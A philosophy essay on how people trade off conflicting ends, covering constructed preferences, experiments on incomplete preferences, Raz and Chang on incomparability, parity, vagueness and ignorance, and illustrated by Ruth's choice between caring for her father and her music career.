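Kim concludes that people often construct their preferences for the decision at hand. He allows that they have stable values, such as wealth and leisure, but each value ranks only outcomes that are alike in every other respect. Together they do not determine whether someone should prefer to be rich and busy or poorer and free. On his view, a person settles the trade-off by adopting a goal for the decision. Two people with the same values may trade money for time quite differently if one resolves to keep her weekends free and otherwise earn as much as possible, while the other resolves to earn as much as possible provided she has one meal a week with her family.

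A traditional decision theorist could reply that people ought to have one coherent set of preferences for all decisions, however they behave in experiments. Kim answers that nobody could have such a set. Any possible outcome, even owning a donkey in a blue hat, might turn up in some decision, so a person would have to evaluate complete descriptions of the world, which are too complex for a human mind to grasp. He therefore limits the basic demand for coherence to a single decision and the goal adopted for it.

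Kim's theory offers a possible objection to claim (a), because he thinks instrumental rationality also governs the choice of goals. He imagines Steve, who is indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, even though one guarantees that he will be flogged. Steve's preferences fit his goal of making money, but he should have adopted a goal that also took account of pain. That case is easy because the broader goal would not lower his expected winnings. Kim then changes the bets so that one offers untold wealth and the other sustained euphoria. He asks which goal would be better but leaves the question open. The same trade-off therefore recurs at the level of choosing goals. Kim suggests that a person can stop the regress with a goal that she adopts at every level, such as being a good son, but such a goal is an end she starts with.

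### Letting people say they do not know

Most experiments on choice force people to pick something, which makes it hard to detect when they have no preference. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided money among three assets that each paid out in a different circumstance. Only 20 made choices that perfectly fitted some well-behaved utility function. More than two thirds came close, in that shrinking their budgets by less than a tenth would remove every inconsistency. The test measures how well people's choices fit together, not whether they had a preference each time.

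Nielsen and Rigotti tested directly for incomplete preferences, with over 1,300 people online. Each question offered two lotteries that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a future date would be a verb. One lottery paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. People could rank the lotteries, say they were indifferent, or say they did not know. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from her rankings and paid her according to her predicted choice in a question she never saw. This gave people a reason to answer when they had a preference and to leave out questions where they had none.

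In the main sample, 39% of participants said at least once that they could not rank a pair, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous options, 76% said so at least once. Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of these incomplete preferences. Among people who were sure of their estimate of the chances, 36% still reported an incomplete preference, compared with 43% of the others, and stating the probability outright did not reduce the share who did. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the main source is imprecise tastes, in this case about risk.

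When the same people had to answer every question, they violated transitivity far more often, and 95% of them at least once chose the opposite of a clear preference they had stated when free to abstain. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as a sign of further incompleteness, partly because they occurred most often on questions that other people had declined to answer.

That interpretation is less certain than the 39% figure. People make mistakes, and their choices vary at random. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, found that such variation, more than incomplete preferences, explains why people often prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one. Some apparent hesitation is also indifference. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick more than one item from menus of consumer goods, and most came close to maximising a utility function that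 included ties. However, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that among people who sometimes put off choosing, most were better described by transitive but incomplete preferences than by the standard model.

On balance, people have settled preferences over most simple choices, but not all. These experiments involved small sums of money or consumer goods, so they are only indirect evidence about someone who must weigh her father's care against her music. The higher figure for complex options suggests that gaps in preference would be more common in a choice like hers.

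### A felt rate is still a given rate

An instrumentalist can accept all these findings. Suppose a student fills in a salary of $38,000. The instrumentalist can say that the student feels, at that moment, that a day off is worth $650, and that instrumental reason can take this rate as given even if she formed it a few seconds ago. Instrumental reason is not meant to explain where ends or their strengths come from.

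This is a reasonable defence of instrumentalism, and it supports claim (a). On this view the student's feelings supply the rate, and the student uses means-end reasoning to work out which job to accept. Fehige's pleasant thoughts and von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles supply rates in the same way. Claim (a) does need one qualification, because a person who already has some rates can derive others from them by consistency, though consistency cannot supply the first ones.

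However, if every felt rate is given, as this defence holds, then so is the rate of under $500 that the student showed when she chose between the jobs. If she gets two real offers, she cannot decide between her rates by asking which of her desires is stronger, because that changed with the question she was asked. Ruth, by contrast, has no felt rate to take as given between 55% and 80% in the case of the touring orchestra. If someone forces her to choose, an observer can infer a rate from her choice, but she might have chosen differently an hour later.

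Either of them could toss a coin or act on whatever she feels when the deadline comes. The student could also ask whether ten days off are worth more than $5,000, but that looks like the judgement of worth that strength of desire was supposed to make unnecessary.

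## The argument that setting a trade-off is judging worth

According to claim (b), nobody can produce a trade-off rate without judging what the ends are worth. Taken literally this is false, because Ruth could get a rate by tossing a coin. A more plausible version covers only people who set a rate for a reason, and the argument for it has five premises:

1. When two ends conflict, means-end reasoning does not determine how much of one to give up for more of the other.
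2. Someone who sets a rate for a reason therefore needs a reason that means-end reasoning does not supply.
3. The mere fact that she has an end, or wants it strongly, is not such a reason.
4. The only other candidate is that what she would gain is worth what she would give up.
5. To set a rate for that reason is to judge what the ends are worth, at least in the amounts at stake.

It follows that anyone who sets a rate for a reason judges what the ends are worth. Premise 1 is claim (a), and premise 2 follows from it. Different philosophers have defended the other three premises, mostly in arguing for their own conclusions, some of which go well beyond claim (b).

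### Whether having an end is a reason

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) gives the fullest defence of premise 3. He argues that making it his goal to kill someone gives a would-be murderer no reason to buy poison, not even a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh.

Raz holds that reasons for taking means come from the value of what the means make possible, whether or not anyone has adopted it as an end. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career, so feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends. She still has a reason to feed him, and therefore a reason to buy food.

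Raz must then explain why a person who neglects the means to a worthless end still seems irrational, even if he had no reason to pursue that end. He answers that the fault lies in how the person functions. Suppose a teacher believes that he ought to care about teaching well. He may be too weak-willed to start caring, or he may care but be too weak-willed to write the detailed comments his students need. Only the second failure concerns means, but both are failures of the same capacity. Raz concludes that there is no separate instrumental rationality with its own standards, which is why his title calls it a myth.

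Most philosophers have not gone as far as Raz. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, reports that Raz's objections are special cases of wider doubts about whether people must keep their attitudes coherent, and that most writers see no special problem about means and ends. Broome objected that if every way of achieving something worthwhile gives us a reason, then someone with a reason to avoid hunger this afternoon has a reason to kill himself. Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, replied that there may be such a reason, but that it is too slight to be worth mentioning.

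Premise 3 does not depend on how these disputes turn out. Broome and several others agree with Raz that having an end is not in itself a reason to pursue it. Fehige, who holds that a person's good consists in the fulfilment of her desires, would reject the premise, and Raz's example does not force him to accept it. He could say that the murderer has a reason to buy poison and that everyone else has a much better reason to stop him. But he would still have to deal with people whose desires yield two rates or none.

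Raz does allow ends to make a difference once they are worth pursuing. If someone has resolved to run a marathon every day in August, the one on the 20th is crucial to them, while for anyone else it is a chance to find out what running a marathon feels like. Ruth's commitment to the cello may likewise give her more reason to rehearse than an equally musical friend has, so they could agree about what music is worth and still set different rates. Raz also thinks that people often choose between options when neither is better, guided by tastes that are not reasons. He therefore supports premise 3 but does not believe that every trade-off rests on a judgement of worth.

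Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that reason could not require us to pursue means if it did not also require us to have certain ends. As Wallace (2001) explains her view, choosing an action means accepting a principle about which features of one's circumstances are reasons to act. If this is right, nobody can accept the requirement to pursue means while rejecting every norm about ends.

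Korsgaard's opponents can avoid her conclusion by giving up the rule. *Against All Reason?* takes this sceptical position, arguing that no version of the rule is both something we can reasonably expect people to follow and something they could violate. Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument applies as much to a person with one end as to a person with three. It would show that Ruth is subject to some norm about ends, but not how she should compare care with music.

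### What is left to deliberate about

Premise 4 conflicts with an old view of deliberation. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." His example is a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal but assumes that end and considers how to achieve it. The example works because the doctor has only one end, which is no longer true when prolonging the patient's life means more pain.

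Aurel Kolnai reversed Aristotle's remark in the title of a 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". Sylvan attributes to him, and to Bernard Williams, the view that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends. On this view, finding means is theoretical reasoning, because it settles questions of fact, such as which train reaches the hospital by noon. Hume would have agreed that the train is a question of fact, but he would have denied that any reasoning remained once the facts were known, whereas Kolnai thought that practical reasoning began at that point. The view Sylvan describes is stronger than claim (b), which leaves open whether reasoning about means is practical too.

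In *What is human agency?*, Charles Taylor explains what deliberation about ends might involve. He starts from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. Someone may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Taylor then distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires, which Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates with a day at the beach. A person who chooses vanilla ice cream over strawberry because she feels like it is making a weak evaluation. She weighs her desires without judging their worth. If she sees a child drowning, she drops the ice cream because she regards saving a life as more worthy than enjoying a dessert. Taylor calls this strong evaluation, which uses contrasts such as higher and lower or noble and base.

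Taylor's distinction supports premise 4 for some trade-offs and counts against it for others. Nobody has to judge the worth of vanilla ice cream to decide how much extra to pay for it. An instrumentalist might say that all trade-offs are like this, including Ruth's. Taylor would reply that Ruth would probably think worse of herself if she gave up visiting her father because she no longer felt like it, but not if she stopped liking vanilla. His argument is about what it is to be a person, and he does not offer a method for setting trade-off rates. Even a strong evaluator who regards care as higher than music still has to decide whether the eighth visit of the month is worth a missed rehearsal.

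### Weighing without a common measure

An obvious objection to premise 5 is that Ruth would need a unit of worth that applied to both care and music, and there does not seem to be one. Richardson (1994), in *Value incommensurability*, traces this objection to a widespread assumption that values cannot be weighed rationally without a common measure. This assumption seems to make it hopeless to reason about ends at all. If all values share a measure, we can only maximise what it measures and cannot question the measure itself. If they do not, rational deliberation seems impossible when they conflict.

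Richardson rejects the assumption with good reason. Chang points out in *Introduction* that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Ruth may be sure that a visit to her father is worth missing one rehearsal but not six, although she has no unit for measuring either. Such judgements may leave the numbers between one and six undecided, and they then limit the rate at which she would trade rehearsals for visits without fixing it exactly.

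David Wiggins also denies that good deliberation needs a common measure. According to Chang, he argues that without a common unit we must give up the idea that a rational person pursues the greatest amount of value. On his view, standards and ideals justify a choice, and people work these out by reflection, drawing on experience and on "an overall practical conception of how to be and how to live". Chang doubts that the lack of a unit rules out maximising, since someone can choose the best option from an ordered list. Claim (b) is compatible with both positions. Sylvan adapts an example of Richardson's in which a diner who wants something light and vegetarian clarifies that vague end by settling on the only suitable salad.

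### Money for a month away from a spouse

A more radical thesis is that putting some ends on a scale at all misjudges them. If so, a person who asks how much money a friendship is worth has already made a mistake, whatever figure she arrives at.

In Raz's best-known example of this, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), someone is offered a large sum of money to spend a month away from his spouse. Many people would refuse and resent the suggestion that they might accept. Yet the same people might take a better-paid job that kept them away from home for as long.

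Raz thinks that both reactions make sense. Taking the money would show a lack of loyalty to the marriage. A job is one part of a whole life, in which work and companionship compete legitimately and people can "strike their own balance". Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs the argument that he builds on this, using friendship as her main example:

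- Refusing the money, and resenting the offer, is part of what it is to be a friend or a spouse.
- The refusal expresses a high regard for the relationship, and it can do so only because of some belief about how companionship compares with money.
- The belief cannot be that companionship is worse than money or exactly as good.
- It cannot be that companionship is better, because people would then gladly pay money to obtain it, and they are no more willing to buy companionship than to sell it.
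- The belief must therefore be that the two are incomparable.

Raz uses "incommensurable" interchangeably with "incomparable". He concludes that only people who believe companionship and money are incomparable can have friends. Raz thinks someone who says that money matters more to him than friends is incapable of friendship, though not mistaken. So companionship and money may be incomparable for one person and comparable for another.

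Chang doubts that judging a friendship to be worth more than a dollar, or two packs of bubble gum, could disqualify anyone from being a friend. Many people have never asked themselves whether friendship and money are comparable, and their answer could hardly determine whether they have ever had friends. She also observes that if friendship is incomparable with money, money is equally incomparable with friendship, so a belief in incomparability cannot express a higher regard for one of them. When people praise a pianist's performance as "incomparable", they mean that it is vastly better than the others.

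She also finds a gap in the elimination. A person might most want to avoid any direct exchange of companionship for money, rank companionship second and put money last. That person would refuse both to sell companionship and to buy it, despite considering it better than money. Raz concedes that this ranking fits how people behave, but denies that it reflects what they think, because most of us do not regard those who pursue money at the expense of friends as acting against reason. Chang answers that they sometimes are, because someone who has the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries, and an equal chance of getting either, ought to pursue friends.

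The symmetry objection seems to me decisive against Raz's explanation of the refusal, though it does not prove that companionship and money are comparable. Chang proposes that a particular friendship can be "emphatically better" than a sum of money, meaning better than that sum and still better however much money we added. This does not hold for every friendship, and she thinks an amiable but rather forced acquaintance with the local butcher is worth less than a million dollars' worth of cars and cruises. She limits the comparison to goods like these because money that paid for her mother's life-saving operation would carry the value of a life.

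Her proposal keeps the two goods comparable but doesn't give a rate for trading one against the other. If no sum could make up for losing a close friend, then the friendship ranks above the money and has no price. Ruth could agree with this and refuse $50,000 to stay away from her father for a month. But joining the touring orchestra would also take her away for a month, and she cannot dismiss that offer as an insult. Raz's distinction between selling companionship and fitting it into a life implies that she may take the job. So even on his view, she has to decide how much time with her father to give up for her work.

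### Comparisons that have no point

Elizabeth Anderson uses a pragmatist theory of value to argue that some goods are incomparable. As Chang explains the theory, calling something good roughly means that it is rational to value it, for example with love, respect or admiration. Judgements about which of two things is better must have some practical use, or they are neither true nor false. Anderson infers that two goods are incomparable if there is no good reason to compare their overall values.

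Anderson describes several ways in which a comparison can lack a point. It may be silly or boring, like a guide to the ten billion greatest artworks of all time. It may get in the way of a choice better left to whim, such as which dessert to have. Or the goods may play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them makes no sense. Anderson thinks that someone who had to choose between her mother's life and a friendship should consider what she owes to her mother and to her friend, rather than rank the two by how much value each contains.

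In reply to the first suggestion, Chang argues that a comparison that is silly in the abstract may be useful in a particular choice. For example, the judge of a youth art competition may have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti. The two are then comparable by Anderson's own principle, and Chang thinks such an occasion could probably arise for any pair. We may also have reason to compare desserts even when we are free to choose on a whim, since one may be more nutritious.

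Chang responds to the example of the mother and the friend by arguing that Anderson places unnecessary requirements on comparison. Anderson assumes that comparable goods must share a unit of value, and that anyone comparing them must aim to produce as much value as possible. Without those assumptions, Chang thinks, the different roles of the two goods do not prevent us from comparing them.

This answers Anderson's argument for incomparability, but Anderson's example still raises a problem for premise 4. On the night of the concert, Ruth might ask what she owes her father and what she owes the friend who wrote the piece. That would give her a reason to choose, and it is not obviously a judgement that one occasion is worth more than the other. Chang replies with a case in which I have promised to attend both a friend's wedding and my uncle's funeral. She argues that my duty to keep promises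 cannot justify going to the wedding if going to the funeral would fulfil that duty better. Her reply assumes that people can fulfil duties to different degrees, an assumption she acknowledges but does not defend there.

It is safer to read "worth" in premise 4 broadly, so that it includes which end has the stronger claim on a person. On that reading, the argument still rules out setting rates by strength of desire alone, but it no longer shows that Ruth must compare amounts of value.

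### The Humean reply

A follower of Hume can accept all this and deny that it undermines his view. Perhaps the judgment that one thing is worth more than another is itself a certain kind of desire or attitude. Claim (b) would then be true, but passions would still set the trade-off.

The simplest version uses Frankfurt's desires about desires. Ruth wants to visit her father and wants to rehearse, and she also wants her desire to visit him to prevail. Her judgement that the visit is worth more might consist in this further desire. The difficulty is explaining why the further desire should have any special authority. It may be only leftover guilt, and a still higher desire to be rid of the guilt would raise the same problem.

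Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have developed a subtler view, expressivism, on which judgements of value express attitudes rather than describe facts. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn argues that valuing something involves a fairly stable attitude that a person identifies with and is disposed to resist losing. Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), holds that calling an action or feeling rational expresses one's acceptance of norms that permit it. On views like these, when Ruth judges that a visit is worth three evenings of music, she commits herself to giving up that much for it, rather than reporting a fact about visits or how strongly she wants them.

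The arguments for claim (b) allow this reply. Raz believes that things have value independently of our attitudes, but he says in a footnote that much of his account can be adapted to views that deny this. He describes Korsgaard's position as one such view.

However, the reply is incompatible with the proposal that Ruth can read her rates off the strength of her desires, because it requires her to take a stand on them. It also doesn't protect instrumentalism. If calling something rational expresses acceptance of norms, those norms can cover ends as well as means, so an expressivist can sincerely call an end irrational.

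### Whether a judgement of worth can be mistaken

We can test the reply by asking whether Ruth could be wrong about what a visit is worth. If her judgement were only a desire, it seems she could not be. Taylor holds that strong evaluations involve standards whose validity does not come from our own desires and choices. Meijer gives the example of someone who suddenly stops caring whether people drown, and who could not dismiss the change as she would a new taste for strawberry. Critics object that feeling a moral demand proves nothing about what we ought to do. Taylor answers that we cannot make sense of our lives without such standards. His answer at least shows that a good account of these judgements must explain why we think they can be mistaken.

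An expressivist can explain much of how someone could be wrong about a trade-off. Suppose Ruth judges a visit to be worth three evenings of music because she thinks her father looks forward to it, when in fact he would rather sleep. Her judgement rests on a false belief, which Hume recognised as a kind of error. Or suppose she comes to think that guilt had distorted her view. Blackburn can say that she now disapproves of her earlier attitude, and that when she admits in advance that she might be wrong, she is admitting that better information or a more mature outlook might change her mind. She can even say that neglecting her father would be wrong if she stopped caring about him, because this expresses her present attitude towards that possibility.

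The hard case is a judgement that would survive every change Ruth could recognise as an improvement. The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that Blackburn's account lets Ruth think such a judgement might be mistaken if it is her brother's, but not if it is her own. Blackburn rejected this. If standards of worth are wholly independent of us, as Taylor's wording suggests, both Ruth and her brother could be mistaken in such judgements.

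On either view, Ruth can judge what a visit is worth, give reasons and later correct herself, so claim (b) does not require mistakes that no improvement in her outlook could reveal. Such a mistake would matter to claim (c), because it would imply a correct ranking that did not depend on anyone's attitudes. Hume can therefore accept claim (b), provided he no longer treats a judgement of worth as a report of which desire is stronger.

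## Options that resist ranking, and four explanations

According to claim (c), there is a correct ranking for Ruth to find by judgement. Several philosophers deny this for some pairs of options. They call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Some writers use the word differently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses it only for values that share no unit of measurement.

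Incommensurability in the first sense holds between options, such as two jobs, not between ends, such as care and music. A person with several ends may therefore never face incommensurable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that a plurality of values does not by itself entail them. Achieving a lifetime goal and eating a gourmet meal, an example from Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, contribute to a life in very different ways, but the achievement does far more to make a life go well. Having a single end does not guarantee a ranking either, as Rawls's case of the person who lives only for pleasure showed.

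Whether two options are incommensurable also depends on the respect in which someone compares them. Two careers may rank clearly for financial security but not for well-being. When Ruth asks which job is better, she means better overall, given everything that matters to her choice.

### The small improvement argument

Raz imagines someone choosing between a legal career (L) and a musical career as a clarinettist (M). The person is equally suited to both and equally likely to succeed, and neither career seems better. The small improvement argument, as Chang named it, tests whether the two are therefore equally good by adding a third option (L+), which is the same legal career with a slightly higher salary.

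1. Neither L nor M is better than the other.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.
4. Suppose that L and M are equally good.
5. Then L+ is better than M, since it is better than L, and L is exactly as good as M.
6. Line 5 contradicts line 3, so L and M are not equally good.
7. By lines 1 and 6, L and M are incommensurable.

Line 5 depends on transitivity. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, show that the argument uses it twice. First, L+ is at least as good as L, and L is at least as good as M, so L+ is at least as good as M. Second, if L+ and M were equally good, M would be at least as good as L+. Because L is at least as good as M, L would then be at least as good as L+, which line 2 rules out. A few philosophers deny that "better than" is transitive, but most people on both sides of this debate accept that it is.

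Lines 1 and 3 are the ones to question, since they rest on judgements about the two careers. They seem plausible because the choice between law and the clarinet differs from a real tie. If two law firms offered someone identical posts, an extra ten dollars a year from one would settle the choice between them, but it would not settle the choice between law and the clarinet. The improvement has to be small because doubling the lawyer's salary might well make law the better career, which would make line 3 false.

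The argument was originally about preferences. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, the decision theorist who later wrote with Keeney about trade-offs. That version shows at most that a person's preferences are incomplete. Raz's version is about which career is better, so it bears on claim (c).

Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out ways the two careers might compare. Philosophers have offered four main explanations of such cases. Those who appeal to incomparability or parity accept the argument's conclusion. Those who appeal to vagueness or ignorance try to explain why lines 1 and 3 seem true together when they are not.

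### Incomparability

Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable, meaning no positive relation of value holds between them. The best argument for this starts from the lack of any rule for weighing one kind of merit against another. Dorr and colleagues trace this argument through several authors. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes imagined three sets of experiments that each support a different generalisation. The first set is the largest, the second varies the irrelevant conditions most carefully, and the third supports a generalisation of wider scope. Keynes thought there was no answer to which generalisation was most probable. In 1975, Hans Kamp asked who is cleverer if Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems.

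In each case, a ranking would be correct only if some particular way of weighing the merits were correct, and nothing seems to favour one way over the rest. If nothing makes it true that law is better, that music is better or that they are equal, Raz can say that none of these comparisons holds.

The main objection is that this last step assumes there are only three ways to compare things. Chang imagines a community of dichotomists, who believe that one thing can only be better or worse than another. A dichotomist is baffled when someone from a neighbouring community says that their two fish are equally good, because he thinks that if neither fish is better, they are incomparable. His neighbour asks him to imagine an exact duplicate of his own fish. The fish and its duplicate are surely comparable, though neither is better. Chang argues that the dichotomist has overlooked equality, and that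 someone who recognises only three relations may have overlooked a fourth.

Chang says that a career in law and one playing the clarinet can be in the same "neighbourhood" of value, which makes it odd to call them incomparable. A defender of Raz can reply that this may mean only that law is a good career and, separately, that music is too. The example shows that a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, is possible, but Chang needs a further argument to show that it exists.

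### Parity

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other. The small improvement argument suggests that they were not equally creative either, since a slightly more creative Mozart would still not surpass Michelangelo. Chang calls the relation between them parity. Two items are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

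Chang uses the chaining argument to show that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable. *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out a version that starts with Talentlessi, a very bad composer. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so a sculptor and a composer can be comparable. Between Talentlessi and Mozart is a long line of imaginary composers, each slightly better than the one before in a single respect. Chang holds that such a difference cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Since Michelangelo is comparable with Talentlessi, he is also comparable with the next composer, and so on up to Mozart. None of the usual three relations holds between Michelangelo and Mozart, so a fourth must hold.

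The argument resembles the ancient sorites puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains does not. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the chaining argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase is not vague. Elson replies that her defence fails and that the chaining argument faces a problem either way. If the phrase is vague, small steps can add up to a difference that is not apparent at any single step. If it is precise, comparability may end at an exact point in the line, which Chang's principle assumes does not happen.

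If Talentlessi is worse than Michelangelo in every aspect of creativity, we can rank them without a trade-off. But as the composers improve, one of them will eventually surpass Michelangelo in some aspect, perhaps fluency. Ranking them then requires weighing one aspect against another, and someone like Raz can say that comparability ends there. Although the improvement is small, it changes the kind of comparison. This seems a serious weakness in the argument, which uses an easy comparison to support a hard one.

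Chang also gives a positive account of parity. She describes the difference in value between two items by its size and its direction, meaning which item it favours.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one item? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Above zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | Above zero |
| Incomparable | There is no difference in value to describe | None, not even zero |

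She suggests that people find a difference with size but no direction puzzling because they picture value as weight on a pair of scales. Parity also differs from equality in that nothing is on a par with itself and parity is not transitive. For example, Mozart is on a par with Michelangelo, and Michelangelo is on a par with the slightly improved Mozart, but the improved Mozart is better than the original rather than on a par with him.

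Erik Carlson, in *Parity Defined in Terms of 'Better'*, finds this positive account sketchy. He argues that parity can be defined using the three familiar relations, so accepting parity doesn't require adding a fourth basic relation.

Derek Parfit had a related idea, which he called imprecise equality. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Parfit held that the Second Poet might still not be better than the Novelist, because the First Poet and the Novelist are only imprecisely equal. He insisted that this imprecision does not come from vague concepts and would remain even if we knew all the facts.

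Chang agrees with Parfit that a difference in value can be large or small without being measurable in units, but disagrees with him about whether imprecise equality is a kind of equality. The example of the poets and the novelist gives a reason to doubt that it is. If two things are equal in the ordinary sense, anything better than one is better than the other, and this doesn't hold in the example. Parfit's relation therefore seems to be much the same as parity.

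Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity in terms of fitting preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that one option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it. Two options are on a par if reason permits people to prefer either one. Rabinowicz, who has also developed the idea with Alan Hájek, starts from all the preference orderings that a reasonable person might have. If one option comes above another in every ordering, it is better. If a career in law comes above a career in music in some orderings and below it in others, the two careers are on a par.

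This explains the small improvement argument. All the jurors rank L+ above L, because the careers differ only in salary. They disagree about L and M, and ten dollars is too little to win over everyone who favours music, so they also disagree about L+ and M. The jurors' rankings have the same structure as the set U of utility functions that represents incomplete preferences, but the functions in U describe what one undecided person wants, while the jurors represent what anyone may reasonably prefer.

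Rabinowicz's account explains value by fitting attitudes, an approach that Chang notes people might reject. Dorr and colleagues raise a more technical problem. Suppose some jurors prefer x to y and the rest are indifferent. Every juror then ranks x at least as high as y, but not every juror ranks y at least as high as x. Ordinarily this would make x better, but on Rabinowicz's definition it does not, because the jurors do not all prefer x. He seems willing to accept this result, but his critics are not.

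### Vagueness

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that hard comparisons of value are vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question, because "bald" has no exact boundary. Broome's example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student in wartime France had to choose between staying with his mother, who badly needed him, and trying to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Broome imagines many versions of the journey. If it is easy and the student will contribute greatly to the liberation of France, leaving is definitely better. If he will probably be caught, staying is definitely better. For some versions in between, neither is definitely better, and Broome thinks this is only because "better" is vague.

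He uses a theory on which a vague word has many acceptable exact meanings, called sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Each sharpening of "better" makes law the better of Raz's two careers, makes music the better one, or makes them exactly equal. On sharpenings where either career is better, line 1 of the small improvement argument is false. On sharpenings where they are equal, line 1 is true but line 3 is false. The two lines are therefore never true together, but neither is false on every sharpening, which could be why each looks acceptable on its own.

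Sharpenings, like Rabinowicz's jurors, can rank the careers differently. When sharpenings differ, it is indefinite which career is better, whereas disagreement among the jurors makes it definitely true that neither is.

Everyone in the debate accepts that "better" is vague to some extent, so Broome's explanation has the advantage of adding nothing new. But vagueness might exist alongside incommensurability. Broome originally tried to exclude this with what he called the collapsing principle:

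*If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.*

The idea is that if we can rule out X's being better but cannot rule out Y's being better, Y is already ahead.

Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* illustrates Broome's argument by comparing a job in philosophy with banking jobs that pay from $10,000 to $1 million a year. The philosophy job is clearly better than the worst-paid banking job and clearly worse than the best-paid one. Suppose the banking jobs in some middle range of salaries are definitely neither better than the philosophy job, nor worse, nor equally good. It would be strange if a single dollar marked the top of this range, so the boundary must be vague. If a banking job is on that boundary, it is indefinite whether the job is still in the range or already better than the philosophy job.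 In either case, the philosophy job is definitely not better than the banking job. The collapsing principle then implies that the banking job is definitely better, so it was not on the boundary after all. The same reasoning applies to every job on the boundary, so the range would need sharp edges. Because sharp edges are implausible, Broome concluded that there is no such range.

Elson's counterexample to the principle is a choice of where to go on holiday. He prefers large countries to countries that are not large, but beyond that he does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The three are otherwise equally good places for him to visit.

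It is definitely false that Ireland is better than France, because Ireland has no advantage over France. But it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland, because France may count as large. By the collapsing principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland. Only being large could make it better, so France must definitely be large. Similarly, it is definitely false that France is better than China, but not definitely false that China is better than France, because France may count as not large. By the principle, China is then definitely better than France, which requires that France is definitely not large. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction in an ordinary borderline case.

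Broome now accepts that the counterexample succeeds, though he calls the preference highly contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases. Dorr and colleagues, who share his conclusion that there are no real gaps in the ranking, also reject the principle. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows how to add vagueness to a model that already contains incommensurable options, so vagueness does not have to rule them out.

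Broome has since relied more on other arguments. One is that hard comparisons seem to come in degrees: as the journey to Britain becomes safer, leaving seems to come gradually closer to being better than staying. Sharpenings explain this, because leaving is better on more and more of them. He argues that if there were a range in which leaving was definitely neither better than, worse than, nor as good as staying, nothing would seem to change across it. He also claims that vagueness best explains what goes wrong when a series of individually acceptable choices leads someone to a worse result, as in a money pump. Broome admits that the argument from degrees is inconclusive, since a rival account might also explain the gradation. Rabinowicz's jury could do so, because more jurors would favour leaving as the journey became safer.

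Chang's main objection is that hard comparisons do not feel or behave like borderline cases. If a man is borderline bald, we may call him bald or not as we please, and two people who choose differently have no real dispute. But two people who disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo do seem to have one, and an arbitrary decision about the word "creative" would not settle it. Dorr and colleagues reply that vague words can also cause serious disagreements. It may be vague whether a certain career is a good one, but someone who wonders whether it is would not be satisfied with an arbitrary ruling. Hard comparisons are more like this case than the case of baldness, where Chang's contrast works well.

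### Ignorance and hidden completeness

The last explanation is that a complete ranking exists, but we lack the knowledge needed to work it out. Forrester argued in 2022 that this may be the only reason options seem incommensurable.

Ignorance easily explains why a small improvement makes no difference. Suppose the legal career is worth 70 and the musical career 74, but people can judge these values only to within ten points. Nobody could then tell which career was better, and raising the legal career to 70.1 would not help. Line 1 would be false, since music is better, but people could easily accept it by mistaking "I can't tell that either is better" for "neither is better".

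Ignorance may explain much of Ruth's difficulty. She does not know how long her father will live or whether she will tire of hotels. But some comparisons remain hard even when the facts are well known. A scholar who had studied every work of Mozart and Michelangelo might still be unable to say which was more creative. Someone who blames ignorance can reply that the scholar knows the works but not how much weight each aspect of creativity deserves. They must then explain what makes one weighting correct, which is the question Keynes and Kamp thought had no answer.

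Donald Regan appeals to the requirements of practical reason to defend completeness for G. E. Moore's notion of goodness. On his view, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, though it may be hard to know which. His argument is weaker if people can choose rationally between options that cannot be ranked.

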